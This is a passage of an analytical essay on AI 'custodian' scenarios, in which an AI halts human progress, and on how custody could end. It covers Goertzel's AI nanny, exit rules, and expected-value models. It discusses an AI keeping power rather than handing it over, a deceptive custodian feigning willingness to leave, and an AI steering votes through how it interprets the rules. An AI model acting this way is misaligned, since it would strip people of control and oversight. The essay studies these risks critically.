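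Keeping people alive would be harder. The custodian would have to supply food, heat and medicine throughout those years, which would require huge stores or a way to produce food without sunlight. If only the AI survived, humanity's stagnation would end in extinction.

The custodian would eventually have to leave Earth, because complex life here will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun evolves. A custodian that froze its own technology too early might be unable to move itself or the people in its care.

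Alien civilisations could also end its rule, since they might be at least as powerful. Hanson expects an Earth civilisation to face competition from them in roughly a billion years, so he objects to the claim that one power could rule forever. Finnveden and his co-authors expect any contact to be billions of years away, and think aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise secure regime. This gives people under custody little hope, because a billion years is thousands of times longer than our species has existed, and the aliens might not free them.

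### How confident are the proponents?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption solid, but they are somewhat less certain that people could align AIs with a chosen goal and keep them aligned. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they say the arguments more robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

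These judgments are about what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and his co-authors note that almost nobody might want to create an institution that they couldn't later change.

There is a general argument that some kind of lock-in is likely. A society can choose lock-in at any time but may never be able to reverse it. Karnofsky points out that, over a long enough time, a society that hasn't done so would keep getting new chances to. If the chance were a constant 0.1 per cent per year, for example, the probability of lock-in within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. But the yearly chance might fall, because a society that understood the danger could make lock-in harder. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his thinking on the subject.

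A custodian world may be unlikely even if some kind of lock-in is likely. A society could permanently adopt a religion, a constitution or a set of human rights and still make rapid progress. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that one dominant power will emerge in the decades after artificial general intelligence, but such a power might want growth. A custodian would have to gain control, keep humans alive, aim to hold them at a fixed level of development and keep that goal. None of these writers estimates the probability that all four conditions will be met. The nearest figure is Caplan's 5 per cent, but it refers to a totalitarian world government, which might not ban progress and would need to last only a thousand years to count.

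## Could AI custody be temporary or open to revision?

A custodian's ban on development could be total but temporary, like a ship's quarantine that lets nobody ashore for a few weeks. If the custodian stopped all development for two centuries and then gave up its power, it would have caused a long pause rather than permanent stagnation.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict what will happen. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs gave up trying to build far more capable AI. Goertzel described one way this could happen, in which people deliberately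 build an "AI nanny" to protect themselves from dangerous technology, either forever or until they know how to bring about a good singularity.

He had already sketched the design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

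- to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing;
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- to avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- to stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals;
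- to avoid changing its goals, or changing its own intelligence rapidly.

Goertzel expects research to continue under the AI nanny, so his proposal is milder than the custodian world. He assumes that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. He picked the 200-year figure for convenience. He calls the idea odious but possibly better than any realistic alternative.

The nanny would hand control to a more capable AI, not back to humans, and people could change the successor's rule only if its design allowed that. The nanny's goals could also conflict. If most people had grown attached to it after 200 years and strongly opposed the handover, it would have to violate either its mandate to leave or its inhibition against unpopular actions. A more intelligent AI might also threaten the nanny's other goals, so the nanny would have to decide which research on its own successor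 to allow.

### The long reflection and temporary laws

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a pause for a different purpose. In this "long reflection", humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then work out what is worth aiming for before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. Ord suggests this might take centuries or more. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he considers almost nothing for a civilisation that might last billions of years.

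This proposal doesn't require an AI ruler. Ord guesses that humanity would be safest with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", and he warns that a world government with a single point of control could lock in bad values. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Robin Hanson doubts that so little control would be enough. He argues that many small choices in the same direction can add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too hard to reverse. To prevent all such changes for centuries, a world government would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. EA Forum's *Long reflection* similarly objects that eliminating nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require irreversible decisions about global government and space, which are among the decisions that people wanted to postpone.

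MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a society on track for an excellent future without having chosen which one. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he suggests that such a society might keep a wide variety of futures possible while being stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. Doing both would be hard, because some people would want a future that required overturning the society.

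MacAskill offers a more modest measure in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He argues that major new laws and institutions should expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew them, because advanced AI could make commitments binding indefinitely. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Another example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill finds temporary commitments most compelling where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AIs or the use of space resources.

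If people did nothing, a custodian with a 20-year mandate would lose its authority when the term ended, whereas one that they merely had a right to dismiss would stay in place. Intelsat's members still had their own governments, money and engineers when the interim agreements ended, but people under custody might have no means of making the custodian leave after its mandate expired.

### Three rules for ending custody

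An AI nanny could last until a set date, until certain conditions were met, or permanently, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*. The condition for release could be a human vote or the AI's own judgment that humanity was ready.

A fixed date gives the custodian the least to interpret. The makers choose it in advance, nobody has to decide anything when it comes, and anyone can check whether the custodian has kept to it. The custodian could still quibble over what giving up power means, for instance by disbanding its police but keeping the power stations. MacAskill suggests that some laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which might suit a world where AIs think much faster than people. This would work poorly for a custodian, because it could prolong its custody by computing less, and people might be unable to check its count.

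A fixed date also stays the same whatever people learn in the meantime. Goertzel accepts that if people discovered how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience because life would be pleasant. His wording, "within 200 years", seems to allow an earlier handover, but then somebody would have to decide when. If people still had no solution after 200 years, he suggests launching the nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for leaving, but custody might never end if people renewed it every time.

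A vote would formally let people decide when custody ends. They could leave early after a breakthrough or stay longer if the danger remained. But the custodian could influence the outcome by interpreting who may vote, what the question means and how large a majority is needed. If release required two-thirds of the votes, just over a third of voters could prolong custody indefinitely. Hanson similarly fears that people would get used to a static world during the long reflection, that many would come to think it ideal, and that a small group could block every attempt to end it if doing so required a strong consensus. Felix Stocker, a critic Hanson quotes, asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

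If release were too easy, people might leave while it was still dangerous. Suppose leaving at any time in the next thousand years would be disastrous, and people vote every 50 years, with an independent 5 per cent chance each time of ending custody by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken release in twenty votes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If release required two successive votes in favour, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent, but people would have to wait another 50 years once it was safe to leave. People could correct a mistaken vote to stay at the next vote, but they might have no chance to correct a mistaken vote to leave.

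If the custodian alone decides when people are ready for release, a wise and honest one might choose the moment better than voters or a fixed date could. But it could set almost any standard for readiness, and nobody could overrule it if that standard were mistaken. For example, it could demand proof that people would never misuse dangerous technology, which they couldn't give without having access to it. Goertzel tells his AI nanny to consider that it may be misreading its goals, but he admits that it could misread this instruction too. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw soon after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

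The builders could also secretly program the custodian to obey them. This override would let a few people end custody, but it would also let them take it over. Goertzel thinks that fear might deter the builders, since rivals who suspected an override might torture them for the password, and that open, international development would reduce the risk.

### A right to leave and the means to leave

A formal exit is a rule under which custody ends. People can use it only if they understand the choice, can want something else, and have the skills and institutions to live without the custodian.

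A society might be allowed to vote every 50 years on whether to end custody but learn only what the custodian teaches. If everyone lives to 80 and the population is steady, people who were adults when custody began would make up about a fifth of voters at the first vote and none at the second. By then, nobody could compare the custodian's lessons with their own memories of life before custody. If the custodian abolished involuntary death, as Goertzel's nanny would try to do, some people who remember that life could still be voting centuries later.

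Before each vote, the custodian announces whether people could safely leave. The voters think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is honest and always right, and a 20 per cent chance that it would say "not yet" whatever the truth. They also believe that some problem makes leaving dangerous, and that each 50-year period brings a probability p of solving it for good. If the custodian has said "not yet" at every one of n votes, the probability that leaving is in fact safe is

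0.2 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

The numerator is the chance that the custodian is dishonest and the problem is solved, and the denominator is the total chance of hearing "not yet" n times. With p at 50 per cent, the result after the first vote is 0.1/0.6, or about 17 per cent, so cautious voters stay. They become more suspicious with each further "not yet", and by the third vote they think leaving is probably safe.

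But the voters also learned from the custodian how hard the problem is. If they learned that p is only 5 per cent, they stay reassured for much longer.

| Vote | Year | Chance that leaving is safe, if voters believe p is 50% | If they believe p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 17% | 1% |
| 3rd | 150 | 58% | 3% |
| 5th | 250 | 86% | 6% |
| 20th | 1,000 | over 99% | 26% |

The AI custodian does not need to rig votes to keep custody, because even after a thousand years, voters who reason correctly from what they have learned see only about a one in four chance that they could leave safely.

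Even if people voted to leave AI custody, they might be unable to manage alone. Food, medicine and electricity could come from facilities that no living person had ever run, and nobody would have experience running a court system or a government. Voters who understood this would have a good reason to stay even if they distrusted the AI.

They might also get worse at reasoning about the choice. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, trade and engineering reward people for understanding the world, and that a society without growth would lose much of this incentive. People who could gain only at each other's expense would put more effort into politics and use moral arguments to claim a larger share. The essay assumes harsh limits on growth, which the long reflection might not involve, and it relies on loose comparisons, such as one between universities and private firms.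 Mathematicians are a possible counterexample, since they have reasoned carefully for centuries without much commercial pressure. But they can check each other's proofs, and people under custody couldn't test their ideas about independence without trying it.

People could first try living without custody on a small scale. A few regions could run their own farms, schools and power grids, and an archive outside the custodian's control could preserve older books. The custodian could then return one industry at a time to human control. If people who had lived both ways still preferred custody, their choice would deserve more trust than the choice of people the custodian had raised to approve of it. But each of these steps would weaken the custodian's control, so a custodian trying to prevent dangerous technology would have a reason to refuse them.

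### Can a ban keep options open?

Some permanent bans might preserve more options than they remove. Nobody can undo human extinction, so a ban on making a pathogen that could cause it removes one option and protects every option that requires living people. The same reasoning may apply to space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and MacAskill warns that a country with a temporary technological lead could use such resources to outgrow and dominate all the others without fighting them. Restrictions on claiming those resources would remove that country's option to do so while preserving many options for the rest.

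Locking in a procedure can also protect later choices. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that institutions such as liberal democracy may need some kind of stability to survive in the long run. Its examples of goals that AI could preserve include banning certain weapons of mass destruction and requiring civilisation to make its decisions democratically. A guardian that enforced only these two rules would leave people free to change nearly everything else.

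However, a guardian able to enforce these rules could also enforce others. To find every secret weapons laboratory, it might need to see inside every building, and it could use the same surveillance to find an unauthorised school. Only its goals would restrain it, and they might not restrain it much. Nerve gas could threaten the other goals of Goertzel's nanny, but so might encryption or any method of switching the nanny off.

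People could reduce this danger by limiting the guardian's powers as well as its goals. A system that could only screen orders for synthetic DNA couldn't close a school or rig a vote. It also couldn't stop an unforeseen danger, which is the main argument for giving a guardian broad powers. But Hanson points out that preventing a few exceptional risks takes far less control than preventing all irreversible change. The case for fixity therefore supports a few narrow bans much better than it supports a custodian that halts progress in general.

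### Why would a custodian keep to the rule?

An exit rule is of little use unless the custodian tries to follow it. An unaligned custodian, one that doesn't share its makers' goals, would have no evident reason to try. It might never have accepted the rule, and no court or army could force it to comply.

Goertzel argues that his nanny would have no reason to become a dictator. The saying that power corrupts is about human psychology, he writes, and an AI built to pursue certain goals needn't drift towards others. But the same argument implies that an unaligned AI whose goals don't favour giving up power won't develop goals that do. He also thinks that the usual arguments for expecting AIs to seek power apply only to an AI that competes with rough equals. But an AI without rivals could still have reasons to keep power. If its goal were to keep people safe, for example, it could do more to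 protect them in charge than after handing over to someone who might make mistakes.

The makers would have to build the goal of giving up control into the custodian from the start. In a paper summarised on LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that a safe AI nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than a self-improving Friendly AI, because it wouldn't radically modify itself and its makers wouldn't have to keep its goals stable through such changes. That removes one hard problem, but the makers would still have to define what counts as giving up control and make doing so one of the AI's goals.

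At least one of the following would have to be true for a custodian to honour an exit rule:

- **It wants to leave when the rule requires it, and this goal outranks its others.** *AGI and Lock-in* allows for this, since the institutions it describes would pursue their values until someone outside stopped them or until the values themselves implied that they should stop. The techniques that could preserve a ban for a million years could also preserve a commitment to lift it.
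- **Somebody else can make it leave.** To prevent coups, MacAskill recommends that military AI come from several providers and that several branches of government oversee it. A similar division of power could help to enforce an exit rule, but a custodian that others could remove would not have complete control in the first place.
- **It loses little by leaving.** MacAskill imagines an AI that cares about people to some degree, takes power without violence and lets them run a sovereign society on Earth while it controls the resources outside the solar system. People would regain control of their own affairs, but not of any future among the stars.

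People under custody would find it hard to tell whether the custodian would really leave, because one that was only pretending could behave the same way until the date it was due to go. A custodian could offer some evidence by giving up smaller powers on schedule, such as control of one region after ten years. But a deceptive custodian could do that too without any lasting loss of power, as long as it could take the region back.

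## How much is a way out worth in expected value?

A shrinking society might resume progress, or it might die out first. Under a closed custody, an AI would block progress permanently but could keep people alive for far longer. One way to compare them is by expected welfare, the average across possible futures weighted by their probability. Nobody has measured the quantities this requires, so the values below are illustrative. The comparison counts only welfare and leaves out any objection to living under another's unchecked power in itself.

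### Exit, ruin and recovery

The model has four inputs:

- w is the welfare of one year of stagnation.
- r is the exit rate, the yearly chance that a stagnant civilisation resumes progress.
- x is the ruin rate, the yearly chance that it ends in extinction or irreversible collapse.
- V is the value of the whole future after a recovery, in the same units as w.

Suppose that both rates stay constant and that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. Let S be the expected value of a stagnant civilisation's future. The first year produces w. After that, there is a chance r of a recovery worth V and a chance x of ruin, which is worth nothing. Otherwise the civilisation is back where it started, with a future still worth S:

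S = w + rV + (1 − r − x)S

Collecting the S terms on the left gives (r + x)S = w + rV, so

S = (w + rV) / (r + x)

The chance P of ever escaping follows in the same way. The civilisation either escapes this year or remains in stagnation and has the same chance as before:

P = r + (1 − r − x)P

P = r / (r + x)

Stagnation lasts 1/(r + x) years on average. S is therefore the average number of stagnant years times w, plus the chance of escape times V. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an equation of the same form for a society that might move to a new state of knowledge or suffer an event that ends civilisation.

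### Four halts compared

Let w be 1 in every case, so that a year of stagnation is equally good with or without a custodian. Let V be 10 million, which would be right if a recovered civilisation produced ten times as much welfare a year and lasted a million years on average.

Suppose undirected stagnation has an exit rate of 0.2 per cent and a ruin rate of 0.1 per cent. It is then worth (1 + 20,000)/0.003, or about 6.7 million. A closed custody has no exit. If its ruin rate is only 0.0001 per cent, it is worth 1/0.000001, or 1 million.

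The exit rate of 0.2 per cent may be too high. Raftery and Ševčíková's forecast gives a 10 per cent chance that fertility recovers by 2300, or about 0.04 per cent a year. This is only a rough guide, because research could recover without more births or fail to recover despite them. The table includes this slower rate and a custody with a one in a million chance of ending each year.

| Type of halt | Exit rate | Ruin rate | Chance of ever escaping | Average length | Value if V is 10 million | Value if V is 1.2 million |
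|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected, faster exit | 0.2% | 0.1% | 67% | 333 years | 6.7 million | 0.8 million |
| Undirected, slower exit | 0.04% | 0.1% | 29% | 714 years | 2.9 million | 0.34 million |
| Closed custody | 0 | 0.0001% | 0 | 1 million years | 1 million | 1 million |
| Custody with a rare exit | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 50% | 500,000 years | 5.5 million | 1.1 million |

If V is only 1.2 million, closed custody is better than either kind of undirected stagnation. The two halts are equally good when V is about 1.5 million with the faster exit, or about 3.5 million with the slower one. In this model, therefore, a halt with a way out is not always better. A way out is worth a lot only if what follows it is good enough to justify the danger of waiting.

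When V is 10 million, the stagnant years contribute only 333 of the 6.7 million in the first row. The total would change little if those years were twice as pleasant, or if they were miserable. Under closed custody, all the value comes from the stagnant years, so doubling welfare in them would double the total.

The rare exit makes an even larger difference. A yearly chance of one in a million raises the value of custody from 1 million to 5.5 million, nearly twice the value of undirected stagnation with the slower exit. This is because custody is so safe that its people have an even chance of escaping before ruin, though they would typically wait hundreds of thousands of years. The value depends mostly on the ratio of the exit rate to the ruin rate, not on the speed of exit. If both rates in the first row were ten times lower, stagnation would last ten times as long and still be worth about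 6.7 million.

### Discounting and deadlines

The ratio can matter this much only because the model treats a recovery in the distant future as no less valuable than one tomorrow. If people discount future welfare at a yearly rate d, the formula becomes

S = (w + rV) / (r + x + d)

V falls too, because most of the welfare after a recovery also lies far in the future. The next table again assumes that a recovered civilisation produces 10 units of welfare a year and has a ruin rate of one in a million.

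| Type of halt | No discounting | 0.01% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected, faster exit | 6.7 million | 64,200 | 231 |
| Undirected, slower exit | 2.9 million | 27,100 | 123 |
| Closed custody | 1 million | 9,900 | 100 |
| Custody with a rare exit | 5.5 million | 10,800 | 100 |

Even at a discount rate of 0.01 per cent, custody with a rare exit is worth only 9 per cent more than closed custody. At 1 per cent, close to the rate Jones's planner used, the two are worth practically the same, because events after the first few centuries count for almost nothing. Undirected stagnation keeps an advantage at both rates because its exits tend to come sooner.

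Many philosophers think that welfare shouldn't count for less just because it comes later. Economists often discount future welfare partly because the future might not arrive, but the ruin rate already covers that risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the discount rate and the chance of extinction in the same exponent, so both reduce the weight of later welfare in the same way. Including the danger of extinction in both would count it twice.

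A deadline also makes speed important. If the civilisation has only T years in which to recover, its chance of escaping becomes

P = r/(r + x) × (1 − e^(−(r + x)T))

Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years, which is too long to affect any row of the first table. But if the exit and ruin rates were both one in ten billion a year, the chance of escaping within a billion years would be 9 per cent, instead of 50 per cent with no time limit. A shrinking population has much less time, about 4,600 years in the earlier example. With an exit rate of 0.04 per cent a year and no other danger, it would have an 84 per cent chance of recovering in time.

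### How dangerous is a stagnant world?

The ruin rate of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent a century, comes from the economist Nicholas Stern. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses his figure for the present world to set the risk in a simulation. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a higher median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100, or roughly 0.2 per cent a year. But *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

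With the slower exit and a V of 10 million, undirected stagnation is worth 1.7 million if the ruin rate is 0.2 per cent and 8 million if it is 0.01 per cent. Uncertainty about the ruin rate also makes the expected chance of escape higher than it would be at the average rate. If Stern's figure and a tenth of it are equally likely to be right, the chance of escape is either 29 or 80 per cent, which averages 54 per cent. Using the average of the two ruin rates would give only 42 per cent.

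Natural disasters make up very little of this risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction below one in 870,000 a year. Nearly all the danger in the undirected cases therefore comes from things people make or do. If a custodian removed all of that danger, the remaining risk would be about the one in a million assumed for custody.

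A smaller population might be less able to protect itself. Geruso and Spears imagine an asteroid that will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it, another fixed cost that a larger society could more easily afford. But this vulnerability adds little to the ruin rate. Even if a small society could do nothing about natural disasters, the estimate above implies about a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from them in a thousand years. As Bostrom points out, humanity has survived such dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, nearly all of that time with far fewer people than now.

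Man-made disasters could be a greater threat to a small population. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave 820,000 survivors today, but only 1,000 in a world of ten million. But a smaller population might also have fewer laboratories capable of making such a pathogen. Geruso and Spears acknowledge that some threats may become more or less likely as population grows, and they leave those out of their argument.

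### Does stagnation prolong the danger?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a more general reason to think that stagnation is dangerous. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of a man-made catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time civilisation spends there, added up over all levels. Faster progress reduces the time spent at every dangerous level. If progress stops at a level with any risk, however small, catastrophe becomes inevitable because the risk recurs every year forever. They illustrate this with a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk then may have been much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the next century again. If such disasters happened often enough, one of those centuries would presumably end in catastrophe.

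This argument gives no reason to expect more advanced technology to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying for disease detection. New technology always raises the risk if policy stays the same. But as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have a more valuable future to protect, so the planner will sacrifice more for safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls. It falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption declines steeply enough, and otherwise catastrophe is certain even with growth.

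In the simulation, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year in about 2024 and starts falling about 25 years later. This gives civilisation about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever. If progress paused for 300 years at that 0.1 per cent risk and then continued as planned, the chance would fall to 48 per cent. With a 1,000-year pause, it would fall to 24 per cent.

In this framework, very slow progress may be no safer than none. With the simulation's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for civilisation to have any chance of lasting. In the earlier example from Jones's model, technology grows only with the cube root of time once the population stops shrinking and stays constant, which is too slow. A lasting exit from stagnation would require something closer to steady exponential growth, from a growing population or from AI.

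The results depend on strong assumptions about policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a bad enough policy failure could reverse the results, and they cite work arguing that actual spending on safety is far from optimal. Faster growth could also be harmful if it sped up dangerous technologies but not protective ones. An earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone drew strong criticism, and *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* advised readers not to change their views much because of that version.

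Stagnation could also be safe if it happened at a low enough level of technology. A shrinking society that forgot how to engineer pathogens would have a lower ruin rate. But it would probably have a lower exit rate too, because it would have forgotten other things, so the ratio of the two could rise or fall.

### Could a custodian keep people safer?

A defender of custody could reply that the danger comes from making new discoveries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by Jones in which developing technology is like Russian roulette, because each step carries a chance of catastrophe while existing technologies carry none. They accept that complete stagnation is safest if the risk comes only from development. In that case, a custodian that stopped all development would save people from a catastrophe that would otherwise eventually happen.

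But this would make undirected stagnation safe too, since it also stops development. If its ruin rate were one in a million, the same as custody's, people with the slower exit would be almost certain to recover. Undirected stagnation would then be better than closed custody whenever V exceeded the value of staying under custody, which is 1 million. The danger of new discoveries would lower V, so it might well be better never to leave, but a custodian would still add no safety during the halt.

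Custody offers more protection if dangerous technologies already exist, because a custodian could dismantle weapons and guard laboratories, while a shrinking society might do neither. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero. A custodian that halts progress would have to achieve the same safety through control alone.

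That could require people to consume far less. In their 2024 simulation, risk at a fixed level of technology is proportional to the square of the share of possible consumption that people actually consume. To reduce the risk from 0.1 to 0.0001 per cent a year, people would have to live on about 3 per cent of what the economy could provide. At today's level of technology, such a life counts as worse than death in the simulation. A superintelligence might be able to protect people with a much smaller cut in consumption, since it could use technology that it denied to humans. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows that the model makes a strong assumption in treating custody as both comfortable and extremely safe.

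The custodian would also be a danger. It might malfunction, or its goals might change so that it no longer kept people alive, and nobody could replace it. Assuming a ruin rate of one in a million requires great confidence that neither will happen. Bostrom warns that when an analysis gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be much larger. Suppose custody's true ruin rate is either one in a million or 0.1 per cent. If V is 1.2 million, closed custody is better than undirected stagnation with the faster exit only if the lower rate has at least an 80 per cent chance of being right.

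If V is 10 million, a closed custody would need a ruin rate below about one in 6.7 million to match that undirected case. Removing every man-made danger might not be enough, because Ord's estimate of natural risk comes to about one in a million a year.

Safety would justify closing the exits only if keeping them open made ruin more likely. A guardian with the same ruin rate as closed custody but an exit rate of 0.04 per cent would be worth nearly 10 million, about ten times as much. A defender of closed custody would have to show that the ban on progress, and not just control of weapons, kept people alive.

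### How large could V be?

The case for a way out has so far relied on a very large V. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) challenges such values. In the simplest model it discusses, Ord's, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries, because civilisation is unlikely to last much longer than that. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth almost a thousand.

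In the units used here, four centuries of stagnant-level welfare are worth 400. Even if life after a recovery were ten times as good, V would be 4,000. Undirected stagnation with the faster exit would then be worth 3,000, and closed custody would be worth over 300 times as much. People who think advanced civilisations face high risks indefinitely therefore have the most reason to favour safe custody.

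Growth after a recovery raises V, but not by enough at such high risk. Thorstad also considers futures in which the value of each century increases in proportion to its number, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, or in proportion to the square of its number. At 20 per cent risk, these futures are worth 20 and 180 of today's centuries. The break-even V of 1.5 million equals 15,000 centuries. From his formulas, it is possible to calculate how safe a recovered civilisation would have to be to reach it:

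| How the value of a century changes after recovery | Highest risk per century at which V reaches 1.5 million |
|---|---|
| Stays the same as in stagnation | about 0.007% |
| Grows in proportion to the century's number | about 0.8% |
| Grows in proportion to the square of its number | about 5% |

The growth would probably have to come from larger populations or other kinds of minds, because individual welfare may have a limit. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, no amount of wealth could make a person's life more than about 1.5 times as good per year as it is now. If stagnant life is about as good as life today, a recovered civilisation with the same population and ruin rate as custody would be worth at most 1.5 million, almost exactly the break-even value. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that a planner accepts very little extinction risk in return for faster growth if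 the value of extra consumption falls steeply enough as consumption rises.

V can be much larger only if the risk of extinction is correspondingly lower. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad considers Bostrom's example of a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction to one or two in a million per century. He argues that this requirement is easy to miss when the risk is given as a total over a billion years, and that people today can do little about risks in distant centuries.

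Those who expect a very valuable future often reply that the present danger is temporary. Under this "time of perils" hypothesis, risk stays high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, falls to a very low level. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model describes one way it could be true. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Nick Beckstead's view that assigning either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years would be overconfident. Even a modest chance that risk becomes very low can make the average V large. For example, a 20 per cent chance that V is 10 million would raise the average to at least 2 million, which is above break-even for the faster exit but below it for the slower one.

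Even a temporary danger would reduce the value of recovery if most of the danger lay ahead. One commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argues that stagnation might be better than growth if risk is low now and will peak at a high level later. Suppose a recovered civilisation faced a 20 per cent risk each century before reaching a safe future worth 10 million. If the danger lasted three centuries, the civilisation would have a 51 per cent chance of surviving, and recovery would be worth over 5 million. If it lasted nine, the chance would be 13 per cent, and recovery would be worth less than the 1.5 million needed to match closed custody.

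### Recoveries that end badly

V also has to include futures in which people survive but use their new abilities badly, as in Bostrom's categories of flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. A society that regained rapid progress could create a permanent tyranny or vast numbers of artificial minds that suffer.

A recovered civilization could also build a custodian. People who ended up under closed custody this way would be no worse off than if they had started there, which limits the effect on the comparison. Suppose half of all recoveries led to closed custody worth 1 million and the rest to futures worth 10 million. V would be 5.5 million, still far above break-even for undirected stagnation with the faster exit. About 94 per cent of recoveries would have to end in custody for the two halts to be equally good.

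Futures worse than custody make more difference. If every failed recovery led to quick extinction, a 15 per cent chance of a success worth 10 million would be enough to break even. But if failure meant a future as bad as success was good, the chance would have to be at least 57.5 per cent with the faster exit and 67.5 per cent with the slower one. Someone who gave suffering more weight than happiness would demand better odds still, and might prefer a closed custody in which people lived contentedly and little could go wrong.

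## At equal welfare, would enforced stagnation still be worse?

The expected-value comparison counted only welfare, but many people would object to a custodian even if everyone lived as well under it as they would have without it. To find out what they object to, we have to hold welfare equal and vary the other features of a halt one at a time.

### Four halts with equally good lives

The shrinking world differs from closed custody in that people can end the halt and nobody enforces it. These two features can be combined in four ways, and the average person's life is equally good in each.

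- In an open decline, the population is shrinking and research has almost stopped, but people could still have larger families or put more effort into research.
- In a dead end, nobody stops anyone from trying to restart progress, but no attempt can succeed. Perhaps earlier generations used up the ores and fuels that further progress would need, and no substitute exists.
- In a revocable custody, an AI enforces a ban on development but will lift it if most people vote for that. People know what they are voting on and could live without the AI.
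- In a closed custody, an AI enforces the ban and people have no means of ending it.

The table shows how three simple views would rank the cases.

| What matters | Open decline | Dead end | Revocable custody | Closed custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only present welfare | equal | equal | equal | equal |
| Only revisability | better | worse | better | worse |
| Only enforcement | better | better | worse | worse |

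Most people who compare the two kinds of stagnation imagine a fertility decline that people could reverse and an AI-enforced halt that they couldn't. These cases differ in both revisability and enforcement, so a preference for the decline doesn't show which of the two explains it. If revisability is worth R and freedom from enforcement is worth E, the difference between the cases is R + E. Someone who judges the halt to be 10 points worse could be assigning all 10 points to revisability, all 10 to enforcement, or some to each.

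Other pairs separate the two features. An open decline and a dead end differ only by R, and a dead end and a closed custody differ only by E. The choice between a dead end and a revocable custody is the most revealing, because someone who prefers the revocable custody must value revisability more than freedom from enforcement. These sums assume that each feature has the same value whether or not the other is present, which may be wrong.

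### The cost of an irreversible choice

One argument for revisability comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that people have an extra reason to delay an irreversible decision if its benefits are uncertain and they can learn more by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that people could clear for farming. They know roughly how much the crops would be worth, but not the forest. They can preserve the forest now and still clear it later, but they can't bring the original back after clearing it. A planner who compares only clearing it now with preserving it forever overlooks the option of waiting to learn more.

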